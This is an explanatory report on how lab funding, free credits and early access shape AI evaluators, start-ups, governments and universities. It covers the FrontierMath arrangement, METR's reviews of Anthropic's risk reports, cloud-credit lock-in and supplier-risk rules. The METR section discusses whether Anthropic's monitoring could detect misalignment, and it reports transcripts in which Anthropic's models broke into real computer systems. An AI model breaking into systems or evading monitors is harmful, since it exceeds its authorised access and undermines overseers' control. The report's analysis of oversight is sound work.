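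According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the questions and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI therefore competed on a test that it owned and could study in ways its rivals could not.

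Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the launch in November, but got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. When it then disclosed the partnership, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement either. This came out in January 2025 in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later said that the contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

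Both accounts can be true if the contract only stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI. Epoch could then still have given its contributors a useful warning, but often didn't. According to TechCrunch, Stanford doctoral student Carina Hong said that six major contributors hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known.

OpenAI had run the test behind o3's score itself. It could see most of the solutions and had given only a verbal assurance that it would not train its models on them. Epoch was still finalising the set of 50 problems that would allow an independent check. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the solutions, but a developer can benefit from seeing a test in other ways, for example by learning what kinds of problem to practise or which version of a model to present.

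In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10 percent. The lower score does not prove that the first was unfair, because OpenAI had used a different version, probably with much more compute, and the problem set had also changed. An ordinary reader of the December announcement would have had trouble knowing any of this.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they join a project, and to disclose sponsors publicly without being asked. It also committed to keeping ownership of its future benchmarks and offering companies equal access to them. It admitted that its arrangement with OpenAI had "diminished confidence" in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. This might have hurt OpenAI too, since a good score on a test it owned was less useful as advertising.

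Epoch was not clearly wrong to take the money, since it had approached several possible funders and good problems at this level are expensive. Its credibility would have suffered far less if the sponsor had paid for the work but seen only a sample of the problems. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have accepted that.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes an argument about how dangerous its models are and invites outsiders to review it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. On 20 October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

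METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its own review "relatively lightweight". It did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier, because it had agreed its terms before the announcement. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made some small changes to wording and method after hearing from Anthropic, but kept its conclusions.

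METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

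So Anthropic let an evaluator publish serious criticism that it could have stopped. METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic in May, when it reviewed an earlier report's claim that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It pointed out, for instance, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Anthropic still gave METR much greater access later in the year, which suggests that labs don't always punish critics.

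Even an unused veto can matter, because a researcher who knows that the lab can stop publication may soften a sentence beforehand. If the contract also kept the veto secret, readers would never learn that the lab had blocked a review. METR worked under stricter control when it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, noting that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

#### More access and more redaction

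METR had much better access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

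To assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

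*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the overall factor was above two, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public statement was defensible, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to two. Readers learned this because METR had access and could write about it.

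METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not see most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and to describe roughly what kind of evidence was missing.

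Anthropic redacted nothing in the October review, when METR had seen only one document, but redacted a great deal in November, after METR had spent weeks at the company. This pattern will probably be common. As evaluators get closer to a lab's most valuable secrets, they learn more but can show less of what they know, so readers have to rely more on the evaluators' judgement.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evidence only evaluators can see is a poor basis for safety standards, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can check accounts against agreed rules without publishing every invoice. Without such rules for AI, two competent evaluators might see the same evidence and disagree, and other scientists can help resolve the disagreement only if they can see the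 evidence too.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to METR's personal ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also stresses that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

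Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic. But the published reviews do not look like the work of a captured evaluator, and the public learned things from them that it would not otherwise have known. Even preparing for a review sometimes helps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems, which found three. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts it had missed, and found a fourth case.

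An evaluator that works with several labs is also harder to punish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If one lab had withdrawn in retaliation, METR could still have published its assessments of the other three, and readers would have noticed that one was missing. A small research group with a single partner lacks this protection.

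### Does support change what researchers find?

Medicine has the best evidence, because researchers have compared large numbers of sponsored and independent studies. Cochrane, an organisation that combines medical evidence, published *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review of 75 papers that each compared studies of drugs or medical devices by who paid for them.

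Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were more likely to report that the product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (risk ratio 1.34, 95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their own results less often.

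The usual measures of quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were about as good as others in most respects, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias may come from choices made before or after a trial, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival or not publishing disappointing results. Companies may also sponsor trials of products they have good reason to think will work, so the ratios do not measure how much sponsorship alone changes results.

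There is much less evidence on technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could establish had received money from large technology companies. The Abdallas compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research and argued that company money could influence which questions academics ask. They did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions.

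*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing how an AI evaluation can go wrong. It examined Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on people's votes between two anonymous answers. The ranking's operators let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good but chance typically moves each score by about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level, even though nobody has falsified anything. The operators disputed parts of the study.

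This is the same selective publication that worries people in medicine, but it involves privileged access for labs more than sponsorship of evaluators. No large-scale study seems to have compared lab-supported safety evaluations with independent ones, and there may be too few independent ones to compare.

The medical ratios should not be applied to AI. The strongest medical results concern whether a product works, while safety evaluators look for harm. For harms, the Cochrane estimate was 1.37 with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could be either much more or much less favourable. METR and Transluce also take no payment, unlike a typical sponsored trial team. And a lab may want to hear bad news before release, when it can still fix the problem.

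In other ways, AI researchers are in a worse position than medical researchers. An independent doctor can study a drug once it is on sale, even if the manufacturer objects. An AI researcher who studies a released model may breach the lab's terms of service, and the lab may replace the model before anyone can repeat the experiment. Medical journals also generally expect researchers to register trials in advance, which makes an unpublished result easier to notice. It seems reasonable to expect some bias in the same direction in AI, mostly through limits on what evaluators can study and publish, but nobody yet knows how large it is. Gratitude, as in the earlier gift experiment, could add to it.

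### Ways to make evaluators less dependent

Legal protection would help academics most. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that labs promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report their findings responsibly. It also proposes protecting researchers from account suspension, for example by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for them. Protection from suspension probably matters more in everyday work. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law, but that does not stop a company from suing them or closing their accounts.

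A good-faith rule has to exclude attackers who claim to be doing research. In computer security, such rules have for years required researchers to avoid damage, leave users' data alone and give the company time to repair a flaw. Labs could adopt much the same conditions, although a flaw in a model can be harder to repair than one in ordinary software.

Standards can cover embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside assessments, and Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Taken strictly, the last condition is very hard to meet for anyone who needs access to Anthropic's models. A standard that required evaluators to disclose every refusal,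 redaction and veto right would be easier to enforce, and it would have exposed the FrontierMath arrangement from the start.

Pooled funding makes researchers less dependent on any one sponsor. Several companies or donors pay into a fund and a separate body decides who gets the money, so no single lab can cut off researchers because it dislikes their paper. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined philanthropic donors to set up the AI Safety Fund, worth over $10 million. Britain's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which started in 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and includes up to £5 million in AWS credits. If most of a fund's money comes from labs, research that all of them dislike may still go unfunded. Pooled funds also can't give researchers access to unreleased models.

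Only the law can force a lab to give outsiders access. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate the most widely capable models, demand access to them, including their source code, and appoint independent experts to help. The EU's voluntary code of practice also asks companies to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models. The EU has gone further for social media, where the Digital Services Act lets academics apply to a national regulator for data from the largest platforms, and the regulator decides who qualifies. Under a similar rule for AI, researchers would no longer have to stay on good terms with a company to get access.

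If access were compulsory, a regulator would have to protect the models from theft as carefully as the labs do and hire people who can test them. Those experts would probably come from the same small community as METR's and have many of the same friends. A government could also misuse its access, for instance to put pressure on a lab it disliked. But a lab that objected to a report would still be legally required to give access, whereas today it can decline to renew its agreement with any evaluator.

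## What do start-ups, governments and universities take on with free or nearly free AI?

Start-ups, ministries and universities usually want ordinary AI services that several suppliers are eager to sell, so they begin with more choice than an evaluator who needs one lab's unreleased model. How much of that choice remains a year later depends on what they build during the free period, what their staff learn to use, and who pays the first full bill.

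### How start-up credits work

Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credits over two years. In the first year, credits cover the start-up's whole bill for eligible services, up to $250,000. In the second, Google gives back 20 percent of what the start-up spends, up to $100,000.

A start-up that uses $20,000 of eligible services a month for two years would pay nothing in the first year and $16,000 a month in the second. To receive the full second-year credit, it would have to use $500,000 of eligible services that year and pay $400,000 of the bill.

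AWS has a similar programme called Activate. According to an AWS guide (2026), its credits usually expire within one or two years, and AWS applies them automatically to all eligible charges, so a start-up cannot save them for its most expensive work.

| | Google | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Largest standard offer | $350,000 for AI start-ups, $200,000 for others | $200,000, with more by negotiation for AI start-ups |
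| Offer without an investor | $2,000, if the start-up plans to seek venture funding | $1,000, or up to $5,000 over time |
| Models from other companies | Not covered | Covered on Amazon Bedrock |
| Right to change or end the programme | At any time | At any time |

Whether credits cover other companies' models may affect a start-up's product more than the size of the credit. Google's start-up credits cover only products that Google owns and built, although it advertises a choice of more than 200 models, including Claude, "without vendor lock-in". A founder on Google's cloud can therefore use Gemini free but has to pay for Claude. Many founders would sensibly build on Gemini, which would make it more expensive to change models later. AWS credits tie a start-up to Amazon's cloud but leave it freer to choose a model, because they also cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

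The first bill can come as a surprise. Google's start-up terms do not require it to warn a company that its credit has run out. If Google reasonably decides that a company has misused the credits or broken any of the terms, it may also cancel the credits and charge list price for everything the company has already used. A start-up that had used $200,000 of credit could then owe Google that amount.

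AWS automatically enrols start-ups that have support credit in a paid support plan. If the credit expires unused, AWS moves the start-up to free support. But if the start-up uses up the credit early, AWS continues the paid plan and bills the start-up until it cancels. The busiest start-ups are therefore the most likely to be billed.

#### The investor's part

A start-up backed by an investor or accelerator in Amazon's network can get up to $200,000 in credits, compared with the basic $1,000. The backer gives the start-up a code to enter in its application and must confirm that the start-up belongs to its portfolio. If the backer fails to check this, AWS may cut off its start-ups' access to credits. Google requires funding from a known investor for its larger credit tiers, and for the top tiers it does not count bank loans, government grants or crowdfunding as funding.

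A company that joins also lets Google tell the company's investors what services the company buys and how it uses them. "Investor" includes lenders, and the permission continues after the agreement ends. An investor might learn from a fall in cloud use that a product is failing, before the founders tell them.

OpenAI also gives partner venture firms API credits and higher usage limits for their portfolio companies, and Anthropic's *Claude for Startups* describes a similar scheme. These schemes let investors offer founders something useful at no cost to themselves. Founders should ask which programmes an investor belongs to, though membership is no reason to distrust its advice on suppliers.

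In May 2026 OpenAI went further and asked for a right to future equity in start-ups. In exchange, its chief executive, Sam Altman, offered $2 million of API tokens to each of roughly 169 companies at the accelerator Y Combinator, as The Daily Star's *Altman offers $2 million in AI credits to Y Combinator startups* reported. The right has no valuation cap, so it would broadly convert into shares at the price of the next funding round. If that round valued a company at $40 million, OpenAI would own about 5 percent of it.

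A company can spend the tokens only on OpenAI's models, whereas it could spend an ordinary investor's cash on any provider's compute or on an engineer's salary. OpenAI would probably get its shares in the company at a discount, because serving the tokens costs less than their list price. Amazon may also have got its shares in Anthropic at a discount this way. A company that was going to spend $2 million on OpenAI's models anyway might still like the deal, because it keeps its cash, but one that would have spent only $300,000 would be giving up shares for usage it didn't need.

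### Do credits lock customers in?

In a June 2023 opinion on the cloud market, France's competition authority named credits and egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud) as risks to competition across the whole sector (Autorité de la concurrence, 2023). It was more worried about large, long-lasting credits for young companies than about short trials. According to LexBlog's summary of the opinion, such credits from a dominant provider could tie customers to one cloud on terms that small suppliers could not profitably match.

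Mondaq's *French competition authority publishes opinion on cloud computing* explains that the risk of lock-in grows when providers offer free coaching at universities and start-ups alongside credits, because young developers get used to one supplier's services. In this opinion, the authority identified ways credits could do harm but did not find that any provider had broken the law.

Two years later the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a longer investigation with much better data. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that fewer than 1 percent of customers changed cloud provider each year. Large customers often used several clouds but usually kept most of their spending with one. Microsoft and AWS each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure.

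A low switching rate alone does not prove lock-in, since satisfied customers also stay. The CMA also looked at why customers stayed and found that egress fees and technical differences between clouds "lock customers into their initial choice of provider". Staff skills that did not transfer between clouds added to the lock-in. The CMA did not attribute the lock-in to credits, which it found were not harming competition at the time but could if they grew or changed in scope.

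The CMA's provisional report *Cloud infrastructure services* (January 2025) found that credits totalled only one-fifteenth to one-tenth of the discounts customers got for committing to spend a set amount. Customer research for the CMA also found start-ups that used several providers' credits at once, or took free services with no intention of staying. One used IBM for six months and then moved to Google, which had offered it $300,000 in credits over two years if it moved everything.

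Civo, a small cloud company, told the CMA that a large rival had offered a small provider's customer three years of free compute to switch, and that customers rarely came back after their credits ran out. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group, opposed any limit on discounts because start-ups value them. Google supports the Startup Coalition and also belongs to the Open Cloud Coalition, which told the CMA that the largest providers' credits were anti-competitive.

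The CMA similarly found that committed-spend discounts influence where customers run their software, but it found no harm to competition from the discounts in their present form because rivals can compete against them and still make a profit.

These findings do not establish whether a particular start-up becomes dependent. The CMA had to decide whether rival providers could still compete, and they can compete fiercely for new customers even when existing customers cannot easily leave. If customers rarely leave their first provider, their reason for choosing it matters a great deal, and for a company with little cash that reason may well be a credit. The start-ups that move between free offers are probably those that have not yet built much.

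According to a third-party copy of Google's 2025 page *Hello startups*, 97 percent of companies in its programme chose to stay after their credits expired. Google's current page no longer includes this figure. The figure doesn't show how many companies stayed because they liked the service, or whether Google counted those that had closed.

The CMA's inquiry group recommended that the regulator consider special powers over AWS and Microsoft in cloud services. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* reports that the CMA's board decided not to prioritise investigating the two companies after both offered changes. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), they agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who switch, for at least 180 days. The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching,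 at least somewhat. That would weaken the technical ties that make a free year risky, but staff would still need retraining.

### France's limit on credits

France's law of 21 May 2024 on securing and regulating the digital space, usually called SREN, addresses part of its authority's concern. It lets a cloud provider give a business credits for at most one year, including any renewal, and bans the provider from attaching any exclusivity condition to them. The government can set shorter limits for particular types of credit by decree. A company that breaks the rules risks an administrative fine of up to €1 million, or up to €2 million for a repeat breach within two years.

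The offer that drew the British start-up away from IBM would probably have failed both tests in France, because it lasted two years and required the company to move everything. Google's standard programme is harder to judge. The first-year credit is within the limit, but the second-year benefit might count either as an extension of the credit or as an ordinary 20 percent discount, which the law does not limit in the same way.

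A one-year limit means a start-up can build less before it has to pay, but paying sooner could hurt a company whose product takes two years to reach customers. The ban on exclusivity seems the better rule, even though neither makes software easier to move, because it costs the start-up nothing and lets it test a second provider while the first is still free.

### One dollar per agency

Start-up programmes generally exclude public bodies, but in 2025 the AI companies made the US government an even cheaper offer. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, began announcing a series of deals that August.

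| Supplier | Price per agency | What agencies could use | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | ChatGPT Enterprise, with training for staff | One year |
| Anthropic | $1 | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | One year |
| Google | $0.47 | Gemini, research tools, image and video generation | To the end of 2026 |
| xAI | $0.42 | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, with help from engineers | 18 months, to March 2027 |

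This removed most of the cost of a trial for an agency, and much of the delay. The agency could give thousands of people a tool and learn which of them used it. Free trials can also save money by showing that a product is not worth buying. In Britain, 20,000 civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot reported saving 26 minutes a day on average, but a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence that the tool had made its staff more productive.

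The announcements of the one-dollar deals did not include a price for the following year. At an illustrative price of $25 per user a month, the yearly bill for an agency with 10,000 users would rise from one dollar to $3 million. Federal agencies start preparing a budget about eighteen months before the year it covers, so an agency that accepted a one-year offer in August 2025 would have had to ask for the renewal money before it knew whether the tool was any good.

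By then its staff would have written prompts, built small assistants and taken the supplier's training, and they would be annoyed to lose those tools. Microsoft's deal gave agencies on its most expensive government subscription up to a year of free Copilot, and included some discounts that run until September 2029. Those agencies had more certainty about later costs, but only if they stayed on the subscription.

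President Trump banned Anthropic's technology about six months after the company's one-dollar offer for Claude, so the renewal price no longer mattered. Agencies that had trained staff only on Claude lost the benefit of that training.

The federal government limited its dependence by accepting several offers at once. GSA also opened a shared platform, USAi, where agencies could test models from different companies. An agency that has run the same tasks on three models has a real alternative when the free year ends. To use it, the agency has to keep the test results and at least some of the skills, which takes staff time that the one-dollar offers don't cover.

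### Memoranda and a national partnership

The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with several AI companies, including Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. It publishes the texts, which are not legally binding and do not commit it to buy anything.

Anthropic and the British government agreed to explore how Claude could improve public services and to continue working with the AI Security Institute. OpenAI agreed to look at investing in British data centres and to share technical information with the institute, while the government would look for uses of OpenAI's models in areas such as justice and education. Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its research tools and planned an automated laboratory there. In a separate agreement, Google Cloud offered to help train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030.

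Most of the verbs in these documents are "explore", "develop" and "work together", so a court would find little in them to enforce. A memorandum can still give a company an advantage. The company's staff meet the officials who have the problem, learn how their data is organised, and may help describe the solution they need. Competitors see the work only when the tender is published. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that it would build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK, starting with help for job seekers. It might have won that work without the memorandum, and one stated aim of the project is for civil servants to be able to maintain the system themselves.

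In September 2025 the Greek government signed a memorandum with OpenAI, the Onassis Foundation and Endeavor Greece, an organisation that supports entrepreneurs. The partners would introduce ChatGPT Edu, a version for education, in a first group of secondary schools and start an accelerator to give young Greek companies OpenAI credits and technical advice. The announcement gave no price for continuing these programmes.

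A British department can ignore its memorandum with few consequences, but a Greek school whose teachers have planned lessons around ChatGPT would find it hard to stop using the product, even though the memorandum probably doesn't oblige the school to use it. In practice, the Greek government becomes committed as teachers and pupils get used to ChatGPT. The British government becomes committed in the same way if most of the training for its civil servants covers Google's own products.

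### A university system buys ChatGPT

In February 2025 California State University, the largest public university system in the United States, announced that it would give ChatGPT Edu to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. It agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million over eighteen months, ending in the middle of 2026. About $15 million of that was for the last twelve months, for up to 500,000 users, which works out to $2.50 per user a month, compared with $20 a month for an individual ChatGPT Plus subscription.

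By default, OpenAI does not train its models on ChatGPT Edu conversations, which is better protection than many students had on free accounts. The university also argued for equal access, since students who could afford a subscription already had an advantage. Critics on the campuses objected to the spending during budget cuts and doubted that the tool would improve learning.

The university paid only $2.50 per person, so OpenAI probably valued something besides the revenue. Hundreds of thousands of students would graduate every few years knowing ChatGPT better than its rivals, and many would later choose software for an employer. The French authority had described the same effect with cloud training. A university can reduce this effect by teaching students to compare models, but a contract that makes one model free and leaves the others at full price makes that harder.

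If the low price doubled at renewal, the university system would pay another $15 million a year, which would strain a public university's budget. But Google and Anthropic would also like to win its half a million users, so it should be able to get competing bids. Its bargaining position would be weaker if lecturers had built course assistants that run only in ChatGPT.

Students can use AI tools that their university has no contract for. OpenAI's *Codex credits for Students* offers verified university students in the United States and Canada $100 each in credits for its coding tool, Codex. A university that chose Claude could find half its computer science students using Codex under terms its lawyers never reviewed.

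### Publicly funded computing

Public computing centres give researchers and some start-ups an alternative, because a public body decides who gets to use the machines and has no cloud service to sell. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which lets researchers apply for compute, data and models. The pilot launched with ten other federal agencies and 25 private and non-profit partners.

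Much of what the pilot distributes comes from the companies whose influence it might reduce. NVIDIA pledged $30 million, most of it in cloud computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in Azure credits. OpenAI and Anthropic contributed access to their models. As with the pooled research funds described earlier, researchers do not have to please the donor. But code written with Azure credits still ends up on Azure, and Microsoft can stop donating.

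Britain has put more of its money into its own computers. Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer at the University of Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA chips. It is part of the AI Research Resource, which the government plans to expand twentyfold by 2030. Isambard-AI is far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. It is too small to train a leading commercial model but large enough for a great deal of academic work, including safety research on models that anyone can download.

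No donor can withdraw Isambard-AI halfway through a project, but its users still write their software for NVIDIA's chips. The university will need new hardware within several years, and that software will give NVIDIA an advantage.

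## How can an organisation judge an offer and limit its dependence?

No regulator seems to have written rules for accepting compute credits or early access. Financial regulation is the closest model, because supervisors have worried for years about banks that cannot function without a few technology suppliers. A charity or start-up can apply much of what these supervisors require on a smaller scale.

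The strictest rules are in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. In the United States, three federal bank regulators replaced their separate guidance with joint guidance in June 2023 (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking regulators issue joint guidance on third-party risk management*, 2023). The joint guidance covers supplier relationships from planning to termination. Under Britain's regime for critical third parties, regulators oversee the suppliers themselves. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, is voluntary and open to any organisation.

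Suppose a safety non-profit spends $200,000 a year on AI models. A frontier lab offers it $600,000 of credits, valid for one year, and early access to new models. In return, the lab wants to review the non-profit's papers before publication.

### List the terms and price the offer

The non-profit should first list everything the lab offers and everything it asks for. The main agreement probably won't contain it all, because credit terms, usage policies and publicity clauses are often on separate web pages. DORA requires a financial firm to have the full contract in one written document, with a description of every service, the places where the supplier will process data, and the notice periods.

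Firms must also keep a register of all their contracts for technology services. DORA, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, makes no exception for free services, so a year of donated credits belongs in the register. The American guidance also covers all of a bank's third-party relationships, according to Reg Report's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023).

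Organisations that rent whole clusters of chips need to read their contracts even more carefully. *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, warns that contracts for AI compute have no established market standard, since such deals did not exist two years ago. It recommends checking every clause before signing, because mistakes are hard to fix later.

Next, the non-profit should estimate what the offer is worth to it by asking what it would buy if it had to pay cash. It would have spent $200,000 anyway, so the credits save it that much. The other $400,000 pays for work that it could not afford or did not think worth the money. If its board would have paid $100,000 for that extra work, the offer is worth about $300,000 to the non-profit, half its face value.

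If the non-profit uses all the credits and wants to continue at the same rate, it will need $600,000 for the following year but have only $200,000, a gap of $400,000. Moving its tools to another supplier would cost a further $60,000.

### Find the decisions that the giver could influence

The third step is to list every decision in which the lab has an interest. For a safety non-profit, these include which models it tests, which results it publishes and when, and which company it recommends to a ministry that asks for advice. Next to each decision, the organisation should note who makes it and whether that person's own work depends on the credits.

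In this case, the lab could influence the non-profit by objecting to a paper directly under the review clause, declining to renew the credits, or giving the next model to somebody else first. Even if the non-profit negotiates an excellent review clause, it might still hesitate to publish a harsh paper in the month before renewal.

DORA comes closest to covering this. Before signing a contract, a financial firm must identify and assess any conflicts of interest that it may cause. But the articles on supplier contracts don't mention gifts or give guidance on what a firm should do if the supplier might influence its judgement. This omission is understandable, because cloud providers rarely ask to read a bank's research before publication.

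One safeguard is to settle the test plan before accepting the credits. If the non-profit has already written down which models it will compare, how it will score them and that it will publish whatever it finds, a later change in the lab's favour will be easy to notice.

### Estimate the cost and time of leaving

DORA is most useful for planning how to leave a supplier. For services that support critical or important functions, a financial firm must have a documented exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The firm must also identify alternative solutions and plan how to move its data and services to them. The contract must include a transition period in which the supplier continues the service. NIST similarly recommends contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI systems from outside suppliers.

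The non-profit can run a small version of this test in a week. It moves one real task, such as grading a thousand model answers, to a rival provider's model and records the hours spent and everything that broke. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, suggests also testing a data export to find files, permissions, integrations and logs that will need separate work.

The $60,000 might consist of $40,000 for eight weeks of an engineer's time, $14,000 to repeat earlier tests on the new model, $5,000 to pay two suppliers during the move, and $1,000 to transfer data. Researchers can easily forget the repeated tests. If the non-profit switches models after using one to grade answers for a year, a rise in scores might only mean that the new grader is more lenient.

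The eight weeks the non-profit needs to leave may be a bigger problem than the $60,000. If the lab can end the arrangement on 30 days' notice, the non-profit will be without working tools for almost a month, however much money it has saved. Windsurf had less than five days' notice when Anthropic cut its capacity. An organisation should ask for a notice period longer than its tested exit time, or make its tools portable enough to leave faster.

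### Check who else depends on the supplier

Under DORA, before a firm signs a contract for an important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm would then have several such contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. AI customers have reason to consider the second point carefully. A customer that buys Claude both directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's cloud has two contracts, but an order like the one in June 2026 could stop both.

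If a large supplier fails, all its customers will look for a replacement in the same week, and a rival that seemed available may have no capacity left. If most safety research non-profits depend on one lab's credits, few will be able to criticise that lab without risking their budgets.

An individual customer can do little about dependence across a whole industry, so the British regime gives regulators responsibility for it. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a cloud outage in October 2025 had affected numerous financial firms. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended that the government designate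 the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the first list. The regime deals with whether the four suppliers' services keep working, and doesn't make their prices or contract terms fair.

### Decide who approves, discloses and reviews

Somebody who will not use the credits should approve the offer. DORA makes a firm's management body responsible for regularly reviewing the risks of its important technology contracts. The "govern" function in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* covers who is responsible for what. At the non-profit, a board member with no ties to the lab could approve the offer, and the finance director could confirm that there is enough money to leave.

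The non-profit should publish the value of the credits, their expiry date and the lab's review rights, both on its website and in every paper that used them. But it can't rely on disclosure alone, because in Malmendier and Schmidt's gift experiment, telling the clients about the gift hardly reduced the favouritism. The researchers who use the credits should therefore not choose the next supplier, or at least not alone. The board should review the arrangement halfway through the year, well before renewal, and whenever the lab changes its terms.

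### What the rules miss, and what changed in 2026

All four sets of rules are mainly meant to keep services working, protect data or make AI systems trustworthy. They set no specific limits on gifts from suppliers or on a supplier's right to review what its customer publishes. Apart from DORA's brief requirement on conflicts of interest, they offer little help with a generous supplier's influence on its customer's judgement. A lab could meet nearly every requirement that DORA sets for a supplier and still hold a veto over the non-profit's papers. The standards that evaluators are developing for their own independence are a better guide to publication rights.

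On 17 April 2026, American regulators replaced their guidance on the risks of models that banks use. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new version explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents. A bank considering free access to Claude or GPT therefore has to rely more on the 2023 guidance on suppliers. CBA's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) contains joint recommendations from four trade groups on the supervision of supplier risk.

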